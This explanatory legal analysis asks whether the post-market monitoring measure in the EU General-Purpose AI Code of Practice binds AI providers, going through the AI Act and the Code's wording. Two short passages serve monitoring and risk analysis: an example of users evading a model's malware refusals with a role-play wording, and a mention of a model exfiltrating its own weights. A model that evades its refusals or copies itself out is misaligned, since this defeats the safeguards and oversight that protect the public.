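# Are the post-market monitoring measures in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI binding?

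## The AI Act, the Code and the question of binding force

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code for companies that develop large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help these companies comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced models. Measure 3.5 in that chapter has the developer keep monitoring a model after its release and gives eleven examples of how to do so, from collecting user feedback to paying outsiders who find flaws ("bug bounties"). Companies within the Act's scope must obey it whether or not they sign the Code.

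The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before that date. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk AI systems but did not defer the duties for general-purpose models (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

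### Models, systemic risk and providers

The Act treats AI models separately from AI systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around it. For example, OpenAI's GPT models are models, and the ChatGPT application is a system. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

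Because "significant generality" is hard to measure, the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a rule of thumb. According to the Commission's questions and answers on those guidelines, the model must have been trained using more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with that much computation typically has about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. There are exceptions for large models that do only one narrow task and for smaller ones that turn out to be versatile.

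A small group of these models carries extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk. Such risks are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products and companies that depend on a model. A model belongs to this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the rule of thumb for general-purpose models. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* confirms that the July 2026 amendments kept this threshold.

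A company can challenge the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the notification that the model is not among the most capable. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties stop applying from then on. If it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

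The threshold is a fixed figure, but the number of companies it covers is less certain. The experts responsible for the Safety and Security chapter wrote in a statement, included with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had drafted it assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that a fixed threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, most of them well behind the most advanced, and urged the Commission to update it.

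The duties fall on the model's provider, which is the company, public body or person that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, even if it's free. A company based outside the EU is also a provider if it offers its model there. A provider places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU, whether through a download, a cloud service, an API (an interface through which other software calls the model) or a finished application. The Commission interprets this to include some internal uses, such as running a model in-house where that is essential to a service the company sells.

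Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes its provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is over 3 × 10^24 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are only its interpretation of the Act, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final authority to interpret it.

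### What monitoring after release is for

The Code's glossary defines post-market monitoring as monitoring a model from its placing on the market until the provider retires it from the market. The AI Act also defines a "post-market monitoring system", but that definition concerns AI systems, not models.

Monitoring after release can find problems that tests before release can miss. Suppose a provider trains a model to refuse requests for help with malicious software. Before release, its testers try several hundred ways around the refusals, and none works. Three months later, someone posts a new wording on a public forum, perhaps a long role-play in a language the testers never tried, and the model complies. Other people copy the wording. The model has not changed since release and would still pass the old tests, but people outside the company now know how to get around its refusals. An employee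 who reads such forums, or who examines newly discovered malware for signs that the model was used to write it, would notice. The provider could then retrain the model, filter the requests or restrict access.

The Code allows for failures of this kind. Measure 4.1 has providers leave a safety margin when they judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to account for safeguards that people later circumvent, capabilities that improve after the assessment, and "under-elicitation", where testers fail to draw out everything a model can do. Providers have to guess how large these errors will be, and monitoring helps them find out whether they guessed well.

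### How the Code came about and how it is built

The Act allows for codes of practice because its own wording on these models is brief. For instance, providers of models with systemic risk must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in a guide to the chapter that the Act doesn't specify what this involves in practice. The Code is supposed to fill in the detail.

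Drafting began in July 2024. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, appointed the thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups. They held three rounds of consultation on the text. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and EU member states contributed through over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The companies that the Code addresses therefore contributed to it, but the chairs drafted it. After publication, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance. The AI Office is to review it at least every two years. A revised text does not apply automatically to companies that signed the old one, and the Commission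 will invite them to sign again.

The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters concern all providers of general-purpose models, and the Safety and Security chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. From here on, "the Code" means the Safety and Security chapter unless otherwise stated.

That chapter has several layers, and they do different work:

- Recitals come first. They state principles that signatories "recognise", such as proportionality to the risk, and tell a reader how to interpret the rest. One of them has readers interpret every Commitment and Measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.
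- Ten Commitments follow, each a general promise in the form "Signatories commit to…". Commitment 3, for example, is to analyse each systemic risk that the provider has identified.
- Measures sit under the Commitments and specify how a signatory carries them out, mostly in the form "Signatories will…". Post-market monitoring is Measure 3.5, the last of five under Commitment 3.
- A glossary fixes the meaning of terms, including ordinary words like "appropriate" and "including". Where the AI Act defines a term, the Act's definition prevails.
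- Appendices hold detail that the Measures call on.

The weight of a line in the Code depends on the sentence that introduces it, so an appendix is not necessarily optional. Measure 2.1 has every signatory identify the four risks named in Appendix 1.4: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Appendix 1.3, however, is a non-exhaustive list of possible sources of risk for signatories to consider. Measures have the firmest wording in the chapter, but they also contain lists of examples.

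The Code refers throughout to two documents. The Framework describes how a signatory assesses and mitigates systemic risk across its models. In the Model Report, the signatory explains to the AI Office why it considers the risks of a particular model acceptable.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* currently lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code. They include the large American companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, the European companies Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs, and the Canadian company Cohere. Kroet (2025) counted 26 initial signatories in a Euronews article of 1 August 2025. Signatories may withdraw at any time, which could explain some of the difference, though the Commission's page does not address it.

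Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and it is still absent from the list of signatories. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also absent.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. On monitoring, however, it is in the same position as the full signatories, because Measure 3.5 is in the chapter it signed.

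The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many companies have taken on Measure 3.5. Many of the 21 are small or specialised firms, and the Safety and Security chapter is relevant to a signatory only if it has a model with systemic risk. A company without such a model may still volunteer for the chapter. In its guidance on signing, the European Commission expects such a company to specify which of its models the chapter will cover.

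### Four senses of "binding"

Whether Measure 3.5 binds a provider depends on what "binding" means. People use the word for at least three kinds of force, and sometimes apply it too loosely, to text that has none.

- **Legal duty.** A provision of the AI Act that a provider must obey whether or not it has signed anything, and whose breach can bring a fine. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, in Article 55, is one.
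- **Undertaking.** Something a company has said it will do by signing the Code. The Commission wants the signature of a person with authority to bind the provider, such as a senior executive. It also describes signing more softly, in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), as a signal of "intent to adhere". An undertaking reaches only those who gave it.
- **Yardstick.** A text against which the regulator measures a company's conduct, even if the company promised nothing. The Commission expects providers outside the Code to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, and suggests that they do it by comparing those measures with the Code's. CSET likewise calls the Code a useful signal of the rigour that such providers might have to show.
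- **Example.** An illustration of one way to meet a duty or an undertaking. A provider that leaves it out has not, by that alone, broken anything.

A measure in the Code can have different force for different companies, depending on whether they signed. Measure 3.5 states that signatories will conduct "appropriate post-market monitoring", which is an undertaking for Anthropic because it signed the Code. For a provider that has a comparable model but did not sign, the measure is at most a standard against which its monitoring could be compared.

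The Code is voluntary, and the Commission's questions and answers state that it "does not impose obligations" and creates no duties beyond those in the Act. That statement concerns legal duties, but a company that signed may still have made commitments, and the AI Office may still consider the Code when it looks at a company that didn't sign. The duties in the Act apply whatever the Code's status.

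The Code does not require signatories to use every monitoring method listed in Measure 3.5. It introduces them as "examples of post-market monitoring methods". Summaries can easily give the opposite impression. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), for instance, says that monitoring "shall" evaluate the model "through methods including" user feedback, bug bounties and the rest. In the Code's glossary, "including" introduces a required minimum, so a reader who applied the glossary to the summary would conclude that all the methods are compulsory. That reader would be mistaking examples for undertakings, and could then also mistake the undertakings for law.

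## What the AI Act itself requires after a model is released

Article 55(1) of the AI Act places four duties on every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. None mentions post-market monitoring, but one requires providers to keep track of serious incidents. There is a good but untested argument that another requires them to gather some information about how people use their models. The Act does not prescribe a method for either.

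### The four duties in Article 55(1)

The July 2026 amendment left these duties unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, makes clear. They are:

- Point (a), evaluation. The provider must test the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and the provider must document it.
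- Point (b), risk. The provider must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including their sources, whether the risks come from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use.
- Point (c), serious incidents. The provider must "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about them and about possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, "without undue delay".
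- Point (d), cybersecurity. The provider must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 55(2) lets providers use the Code, or another adequate means, to show that they meet these duties.

Evaluation falls mostly before release. *Recital 114*, in the European Commission's online edition, describes providers evaluating a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", and "in particular" leaves room for later tests. Cybersecurity has to continue after release, because a model can be stolen at any time. *Recital 115*, in the same edition, extends the protection "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle". The factors it lists include model theft, accidental leaks and "circumvention of safety measures", which gives a provider some reason to notice when people find ways around a model's refusals. But points (b) and (c) are much more relevant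 to monitoring.

### Whether the duty to assess risk continues after release

Point (b) does not specify when a provider must assess risks. A company could argue that "possible" risks that "may stem" from use are risks to forecast, and that it has met its duty once it has forecast them carefully and released the model.

The European Commission interprets the duty differently in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large training run that gives the model its general capabilities and to continue through its time on the market, including any further development by the provider before or after release. Risk assessment and mitigation "must be carried out continuously for each model throughout its entire lifecycle". The Commission accepts a mix of ongoing measures and more thorough ones at regular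 intervals and before key decisions, as long as they are effective, adequate and proportionate to the risks. But the guidelines do not bind providers.

The Act itself also counts against reading point (b) as covering only forecasts made before release. A company that released a model in 2024 without assessing its systemic risks has until 2 August 2027 to comply with Article 55, so it will have to do the assessment while people are using the model. The same can happen if the Commission designates a model as having systemic risk after it has reached the market, because the duties then start when the provider learns of the decision. If point (b) covered only forecasts, it would require nothing of these providers.

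So a provider can be required to assess a model after release. The Commission relies on the word "continuously" for the separate question of whether the provider must keep repeating the assessment, but that word comes from recital 114 and does not appear in Article 55.

### Post-market monitoring in recital 114

A recital is part of a law's preamble, where legislators explain the articles that follow. According to recital 114, providers of models with systemic risk "should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks, including for example by" adopting risk-management policies, implementing post-market monitoring, taking appropriate measures along the model's lifecycle and cooperating with other companies in the supply chain. Monitoring is only one of four examples, so a provider that continuously assessed and mitigated risks by other means would still be doing what the recital describes.

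The European Commission's summaries give post-market monitoring even less prominence. Its guidelines cite recital 114 to explain the model lifecycle, mentioning the "appropriate measures" but leaving out post-market monitoring. Its questions and answers list the four duties without mentioning monitoring.

A recital has no binding force by itself, but courts and regulators use recitals to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the 2026 amendment, explains. Recital 114 could not create a duty to assess and mitigate risks from use if Article 55 contained none. But Article 55 does contain that duty, in very general words, and a court could use the recital to help work out what those words involve.

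It would look at other things too. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of a different part of the Code, sets out the common methods of interpretation: the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. The analysis also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect.

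For point (b), most of these favour a duty that includes some monitoring. The wording covers risks from use. Under Article 56, codes of practice are to take account of how risks may "emerge and materialise along the AI value chain", and much of that happens after release. A duty to mitigate risks would also have little effect if providers never found out whether their mitigations worked. But proportionality limits how much monitoring a provider would have to do.

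### The argument for an implied duty to monitor

The argument has three steps:

1. A provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks that arise from the use of its model.
2. It cannot do this without information about how people use the model.
3. It must therefore have some means of gathering that information.

Point (b) directly supports the claim about risks from use, and the cases of older models and newly designated ones show that the assessment may have to take place after release.

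The claim about information is easier to dispute. A provider can learn a lot about a released model without reading any user conversations. It can rerun its tests with stronger techniques, test how the model behaves with new tools, or study what outside researchers publish about similar models. A provider that did all this every month could fairly say it was still assessing the model's risks.

A provider with no information from outside the company would be assessing only part of a model's risks. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Tests can establish whether a model can help someone write malicious software, and perhaps how good the software would be. They are a poor guide to how many people are trying, how often those people succeed, or whether they have found a method the testers never thought of, so the provider would be guessing at the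 probability of harm.

That information does not have to come from users' conversations. Some companies let anyone download their models and run them on their own computers, so the companies cannot see what people do with them. These companies still have to comply with Article 55 if their models have systemic risk, and they never could if point (b) required providers to inspect every user's conversations. They can, however, read public reports of misuse, follow outside research and talk to businesses that build on the model. The claim holds if "information about use" includes such indirect evidence.

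The argument supports a fairly weak duty. A provider must have some way of finding out about risks that emerge in use, proportionate to those risks. The argument does not establish that a provider must run a bug bounty, use any other particular method on the Code's list, or write a monitoring plan. A company whose monitoring consisted of one employee reading security forums would have "some means" of gathering information. The dispute would then be about whether one employee was enough for a model with, say, a hundred million users.

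A provider facing a fine could also argue that the law should state a duty clearly before anyone is punished for breaching it, and that a duty that takes three steps to derive is not clear. This objection has some force against a charge of failing to monitor, but the Commission could instead charge the provider with breaching the duty to assess risks, which is in the text of the Act. It could ask how the provider had assessed the risks from use since release, and a provider with no information from that period would struggle to answer.

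### Serious incidents

Point (c) is a firmer basis for monitoring because the article includes the words "keep track of". A provider also cannot document or report an incident without first finding out about it.

The Act is less clear about how hard a provider has to look for incidents. Under recital 115, a provider should keep track of an incident if the development or use of its model "causes a serious incident", which suggests that tracking starts only once something has happened. On that reading, a provider could wait for incidents to come to its attention and then keep good records, but the providers that looked least would have the least to report. Article 73, which covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems, sets deadlines that run from when a company "becomes aware" of an incident, but point (c) has no such wording.

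On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for incident reports, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes as a means of demonstrating compliance with point (c). According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, the Commission considers it essential that providers have processes for tracking relevant information before a serious incident occurs, because the evidence is often scattered and short-lived. For example, a company that deletes its logs after 30 days and learns of an incident 40 days after it happened may no longer be able to establish what the model produced. The template cannot add to the duty in point (c), but it shows how the Commission understands "keep track of".

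Commitment 9 of the Code is an undertaking by signatories to have such processes, although the act legal summary describes it as "a set of binding obligations". Providers outside the Code therefore have only the shorter duty in point (c).

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers only AI systems, although Article 55 uses the term for models. In paragraph 103 of the Commission's guidelines, the AI Office adapts the definition to models. A serious incident is then any incident or malfunction of a model that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

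- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The AI Office adds serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model or its physical infrastructure, because they may affect the provider's duties on systemic risk and cybersecurity. These breaches include cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of the model's parameters, which means that someone copies them out of the company or the model does so itself.

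The word "indirectly" makes serious incidents much harder to track. Suppose a hospital uses software that another company has built on a provider's model, and the model malfunctions and a patient is seriously harmed as a result. The AI Office would treat this as a serious incident for the model's provider, which may never have heard of the hospital. Even if the software counts as a high-risk system, Article 73 only requires its maker to report to the national authorities, which then notify the Commission. It doesn't require the authorities or the Commission to tell the model's provider. A provider that wants to learn of such incidents therefore needs its own channel to the businesses that build on its model.

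Point (c) is otherwise narrow. Except for cybersecurity breaches, it covers only listed events that have already happened. A forum post that explains how to get around a model's refusals is not a serious incident until someone uses the method and one of the listed events results. If the Act requires a provider to look for such posts, it does so through point (b).

It is already unclear which incidents the Act requires providers to report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether the Act required a report that OpenAI submitted. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 will not settle such questions, because it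 expressly excludes the reporting duty for models.

### The comparison with high-risk AI systems

Article 72 of the Act expressly requires post-market monitoring, but it applies to high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems for border control, the courts or medical devices. Their providers must "establish and document a post-market monitoring system" and "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on an AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can check whether it still complies with the Act.

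| | High-risk AI systems | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring system | Article 72 requires one | Article 55 does not mention one; recital 114 gives monitoring as an example |
| Written monitoring plan | Article 72 requires one, as part of the technical documentation | Article 55 does not mention one |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | At most 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the incident | "Without undue delay" |
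| Where reports go | National market surveillance authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |

The 2026 amendment made Article 72 more flexible. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template. According to recital 41 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this lets providers tailor monitoring to their organisations. Providers must still have both a monitoring system and a monitoring plan, as Steptoe points out. They have some time to prepare, because the rules that classify AI systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

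A model provider could base an argument on this contrast, since legislators knew how to write a monitoring duty and wrote a detailed one for high-risk systems but nothing similar for models. The recitals also differ. Recital 155, which appears in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, a law firm's annotated edition of the Act, states that all providers of high-risk systems "should have a post-market monitoring system in place", rather than offering this as an example. When legislators amended the Act in 2026, they changed Article 72 but not Article 55(1).

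This is convincing for the documented monitoring system and plan in Article 72. The Act explicitly requires them of one group of providers, so it would be hard to argue that another group must have them too when its own article doesn't mention them.

The contrast is much weaker evidence against a duty to gather some information about use. Article 55(1) leaves out nearly all methods for assessing risk because the Act leaves them to codes of practice, which under Article 56 should cover the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risks. If the absence of monitoring from Article 55(1) meant that providers could do without it, they could also do without most other forms of risk assessment.

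Article 72 also has a different purpose. Its monitoring lets a provider check a product against the Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems, and those requirements do not apply to models. Little follows from the 2026 amendment either, because legislators passed it to make the Act easier to implement and were unlikely to use it to add a monitoring duty.

Some companies will have duties under both articles. A model provider that also sells a high-risk system built on its model must have an Article 72 monitoring system for that product and, in many cases, must report serious incidents involving the product to the AI Office. The data it collects would presumably also help it assess the model's risks, at least in that product.

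## Which parts of the monitoring measure are commitments and which are examples

A company that signs the Code commits to monitoring its model after release. It must take into account the eleven monitoring methods that the Code lists, but it does not have to use any particular one. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025), the official text, places the list in the middle of Measure 3.5, after the general commitment to monitor and before a much more specific commitment to give independent evaluators free access to the model. A signatory could leave out much of the list and still comply with the Code, but it would have to meet both of these commitments.

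### The wording, clause by clause

Signatories "will conduct appropriate post-market monitoring" to learn whether a systemic risk may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. The word "will" makes monitoring a commitment, but signatories have some latitude in how they do it because the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk.

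The two purposes also give some idea of what the monitoring has to be able to detect. In the Model Report, a signatory sets out the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the model's risks would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the signatory may have to update the report. For example, if a signatory's case assumes that hardly anyone can get around the model's refusals, monitoring that could not show when this had stopped being true would not serve its purpose.

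Other parts of the Code extend the undertaking. Under Measure 1.2, signatories assess risks "continuously" along the model's lifecycle, partly through post-market monitoring, so a single review six months after release would not be enough. Commitment 3 makes monitoring part of the analysis of each systemic risk a signatory has identified. Those risks always include the four named in Appendix 1.4, so a company that monitored only for cyberattacks would miss the other three. Signatories can, however, use one method to monitor several risks.

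The monitoring also has to gather information about the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Propensities are tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive. Affordances are what the model's setting allows it to do, such as running code or using a browser. The wording is otherwise firm, but "and/or" would literally let a signatory gather information about only one of the four. That reading would be hard to defend for most risks, because a company that kept retesting its model's capabilities but learned nothing about the model's effects would struggle to say whether the risk was still acceptable.

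A signatory that offers AI systems built on its own model also has to monitor the model inside those systems. OpenAI, for instance, has to monitor its models as part of ChatGPT. This is also a commitment, but it doesn't apply to a company that only publishes a model for others to download.

The wording is weaker for forecasting. A signatory defines tiers of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do. In its Framework, it estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. Signatories will use "best efforts" to conduct monitoring that helps with these estimates. The glossary does not define the phrase, but it ordinarily means trying hard, not succeeding, so a signatory that made a serious attempt could keep its word even if its monitoring produced nothing useful for forecasting.

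The commitment on methods is weaker still. Under it, the monitoring will "take into account the exemplary methods listed below". The Code introduces these methods as "examples", which suggests that "exemplary" does not mean "worth imitating" and that the list is not a recommendation. A signatory must consider the eleven methods when it designs its monitoring, but it may decide against any of them, for instance because it thinks a bug bounty would add little. A company that never looked at the list would break this undertaking even if its monitoring were otherwise excellent.

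An outsider could hardly tell these two companies apart, but the AI Office might be able to. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment so they can show them to the AI Office on request. The Code does not require a written decision on each of the eleven methods, and signatories may wait to compile the information until the AI Office asks for it. Still, a company that wrote down its reasons at the time would find it much easier to show that it had taken the list into account.

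### The eleven methods

| | Method | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | End-user feedback | Collecting comments from people who use the model |
| 2 | Reporting channels | Giving people a way to report problems, possibly anonymously |
| 3 | Incident reporting forms | Providing a form for incidents, including serious ones |
| 4 | Bug bounties | Paying outsiders who find flaws |
| 5 | Community evaluations and public leaderboards | Setting up tests that outsiders help to run, and public rankings of the results |
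| 6 | Dialogues with affected stakeholders | Talking frequently with groups that the model affects |
| 7 | Monitoring of public sources | Searching software repositories, known malware, forums or social media for patterns of use |
| 8 | Support for scientific study | Working with academics, civil society, regulators or independent researchers who study the model |
| 9 | Privacy-preserving logging | Analysing inputs, outputs and metadata, for example with watermarks that help to trace a text or image back to the model |
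| 10 | Information about breaches | Collecting information about violations of the model's use restrictions and the incidents that follow |
| 11 | Monitoring of what outsiders cannot see | Examining, for example, the hidden chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) of a model that is not available for download |

The list of methods has "and/or" before its last item and sets no minimum number. Some of the methods would make little sense for some providers. Logging, for instance, does not work for a model that people download and run themselves, whereas any provider can search public forums.

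The measure can also be read more strictly. Grammatically, the monitoring, rather than the signatory, has to take the methods into account, so one could argue that a company is not allowed to consider all eleven and then reject them all, because its monitoring would have to reflect the list somehow. Even then, the company would choose which methods to use. The practical difference is also small, because a company could hardly monitor a model without using some of the listed methods. User feedback, incident reports, public forums, logs and outside research cover most of the possible sources of information about a released model.

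### Free access for independent evaluators

The most specific undertaking in Measure 3.5 comes after the list. Signatories "will provide an adequate number of independent external evaluators with adequate free access" to:

- the most capable version of the model on the market, with regard to the risk in question;
- the chains of thought of that version, if available; and
- the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, along with its chains of thought if available.

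The version with the fewest mitigations may be a "helpful-only" model, which the provider has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators who can test only the public version may learn little except that it refuses. With the helpful-only version, they can find out what the model could do for someone who got around the refusals.

A signatory can provide the access through an API, on its own premises, on hardware that it supplies or by publishing the model's parameters. Publishing the parameters therefore provides much of the access, but if the signatory also keeps an unpublished helpful-only version, evaluators should have access to that too.

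"Free" could mean free of charge or unrestricted. It more likely means free of charge, because in the corresponding passage of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) signatories were to provide "free research API credits".

The evaluators must be independent, defined in the glossary as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. A signatory must publish its criteria for assessing evaluators' applications. It may apply stricter criteria, and admit fewer evaluators, for the version with few mitigations than for the public one. It may use their results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk from the model, and must not train its models on their test inputs or the resulting outputs without their express permission.

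The signatory also undertakes not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. A company may not sue them or close their accounts, for example, as long as they:

- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the signatory has expressly allowed it;
- do not intentionally access or use confidential user data in violation of EU law, and handle any they come across with care;
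- do not intentionally use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety and security;
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone; and
- follow the signatory's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

Under that procedure, the company cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

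This undertaking is also loosely worded. The glossary does not define "adequate", so a signatory and the AI Office could disagree about whether three evaluators are enough, though having no evaluators would clearly be inadequate. This is also one of the few parts of Measure 3.5 that an outsider can check, because anyone can look for the published criteria on a company's website.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code separately covers independent evaluations in the full risk assessment before a model's release. A signatory that searches for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any may go ahead without them, provided that it allows for the extra uncertainty. Measure 3.5 has no such exception for access after release. Smaller companies may ask the AI Office for support, but the text does not exempt them.

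### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

The only exemption from the access undertaking is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with another model, which the Code calls the safe reference model. Appendix 2 sets the conditions each model must meet.

A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and have its Model Report with the AI Office. The signatory must also know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes is true of the signatory's own models. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe the model's risks are unacceptable.

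The new model qualifies if the signatory:

- foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question;
- finds that it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk; and
- knows of no other difference, and has no other reason to believe, that the risk is materially greater.

Where the signatory is uncertain about the test results or about the reference model, it has to leave a wide enough safety margin.

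Suppose a provider completes the full assessment of its flagship model in March and sends the AI Office the Model Report. In June it releases a smaller version that scores lower on every relevant test. If the other conditions hold, the provider does not have to give evaluators access to the smaller model. In September it releases an update that is much better at finding software vulnerabilities but otherwise little changed. The exemption applies to each risk separately, so the provider would have to give evaluators access to study cyberattacks, though perhaps not to study harmful manipulation.

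The signatory makes this judgement itself but must justify it in the Model Report, where the AI Office can examine it. If the reference model later loses its status, for example because a serious flaw is discovered, the signatory has six months to find another reference model or treat the exempted model like any other.

Within Measure 3.5, the exemption removes only the duty to provide access, so the provider in the example still has to monitor its smaller model. The exemption is also of little use for a new flagship model, because a flagship normally scores higher than its predecessors.

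### How the Code makes other lists firmer

The drafters had several ways of giving a list more force, and they used none of them for the monitoring methods.

The clearest contrast is Measure 6.2, which covers security, defined in the Code as protecting the model against theft and unauthorised access. Appendix 4 pairs each security measure with an objective. For instance, signatories filter their email to reduce the risk that someone tricks an employee into giving them access. A signatory may depart from a listed measure, but it must then adopt another that achieves the same objective and justify the substitute in its Model Report.

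Bug bounties are on both lists. In Appendix 4, a bounty programme serves to check the software through which outsiders can reach the company's network. A signatory that should have one under that appendix but doesn't must check the software by other means. Measure 3.5 lists bug bounties as a monitoring method without giving them an objective of their own, so a signatory can leave them out without replacing them, as long as its monitoring as a whole is still appropriate.

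The list in Measure 8.1, which covers how a company divides responsibility for systemic risk, has a different kind of force. A signatory that takes all the listed steps, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed under the Code to have fulfilled the measure. One step is to assign oversight of systemic risk to a board committee or similar body. This presumption applies to a single measure of the Code and is not the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard gives under the AI Act. A signatory may organise itself differently, but it then has to show by other means that its arrangements are good enough.

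Signatories do not have to use all eleven listed monitoring methods, but doing so gives them no safe harbour, because there is no presumption that using the methods makes monitoring "appropriate". A company could adopt all eleven and still fall short, for example if it collected thousands of user reports and nobody read them.

The Code also uses "including", and other forms of the word, to mark a required minimum. A few lines above the list, Measure 3.5 provides that the monitoring will "include" monitoring the model in the signatory's own AI systems. It calls the eleven methods "examples" instead, which suggests that they are not a required minimum.

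The monitoring list is most similar to the examples of model evaluation methods in Measure 3.2 and of safety mitigations in Measure 5.1. It has slightly more force because those measures, unlike the monitoring measure, contain no instruction to take the examples into account.

The contrast between the lists may partly reflect the habits of different drafters rather than a decision about how binding each list should be. Three working groups, on risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance, drafted the chapter, and the lists for monitoring, security and internal responsibilities came from different groups. But the conclusion does not depend on the contrast, because the word "examples" is clear enough by itself. A recital also supports the conclusion, since signatories recognise there that a provider may reach equal or better safety by more efficient means, and that such innovations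 deserve recognition.

### The same methods for serious incidents

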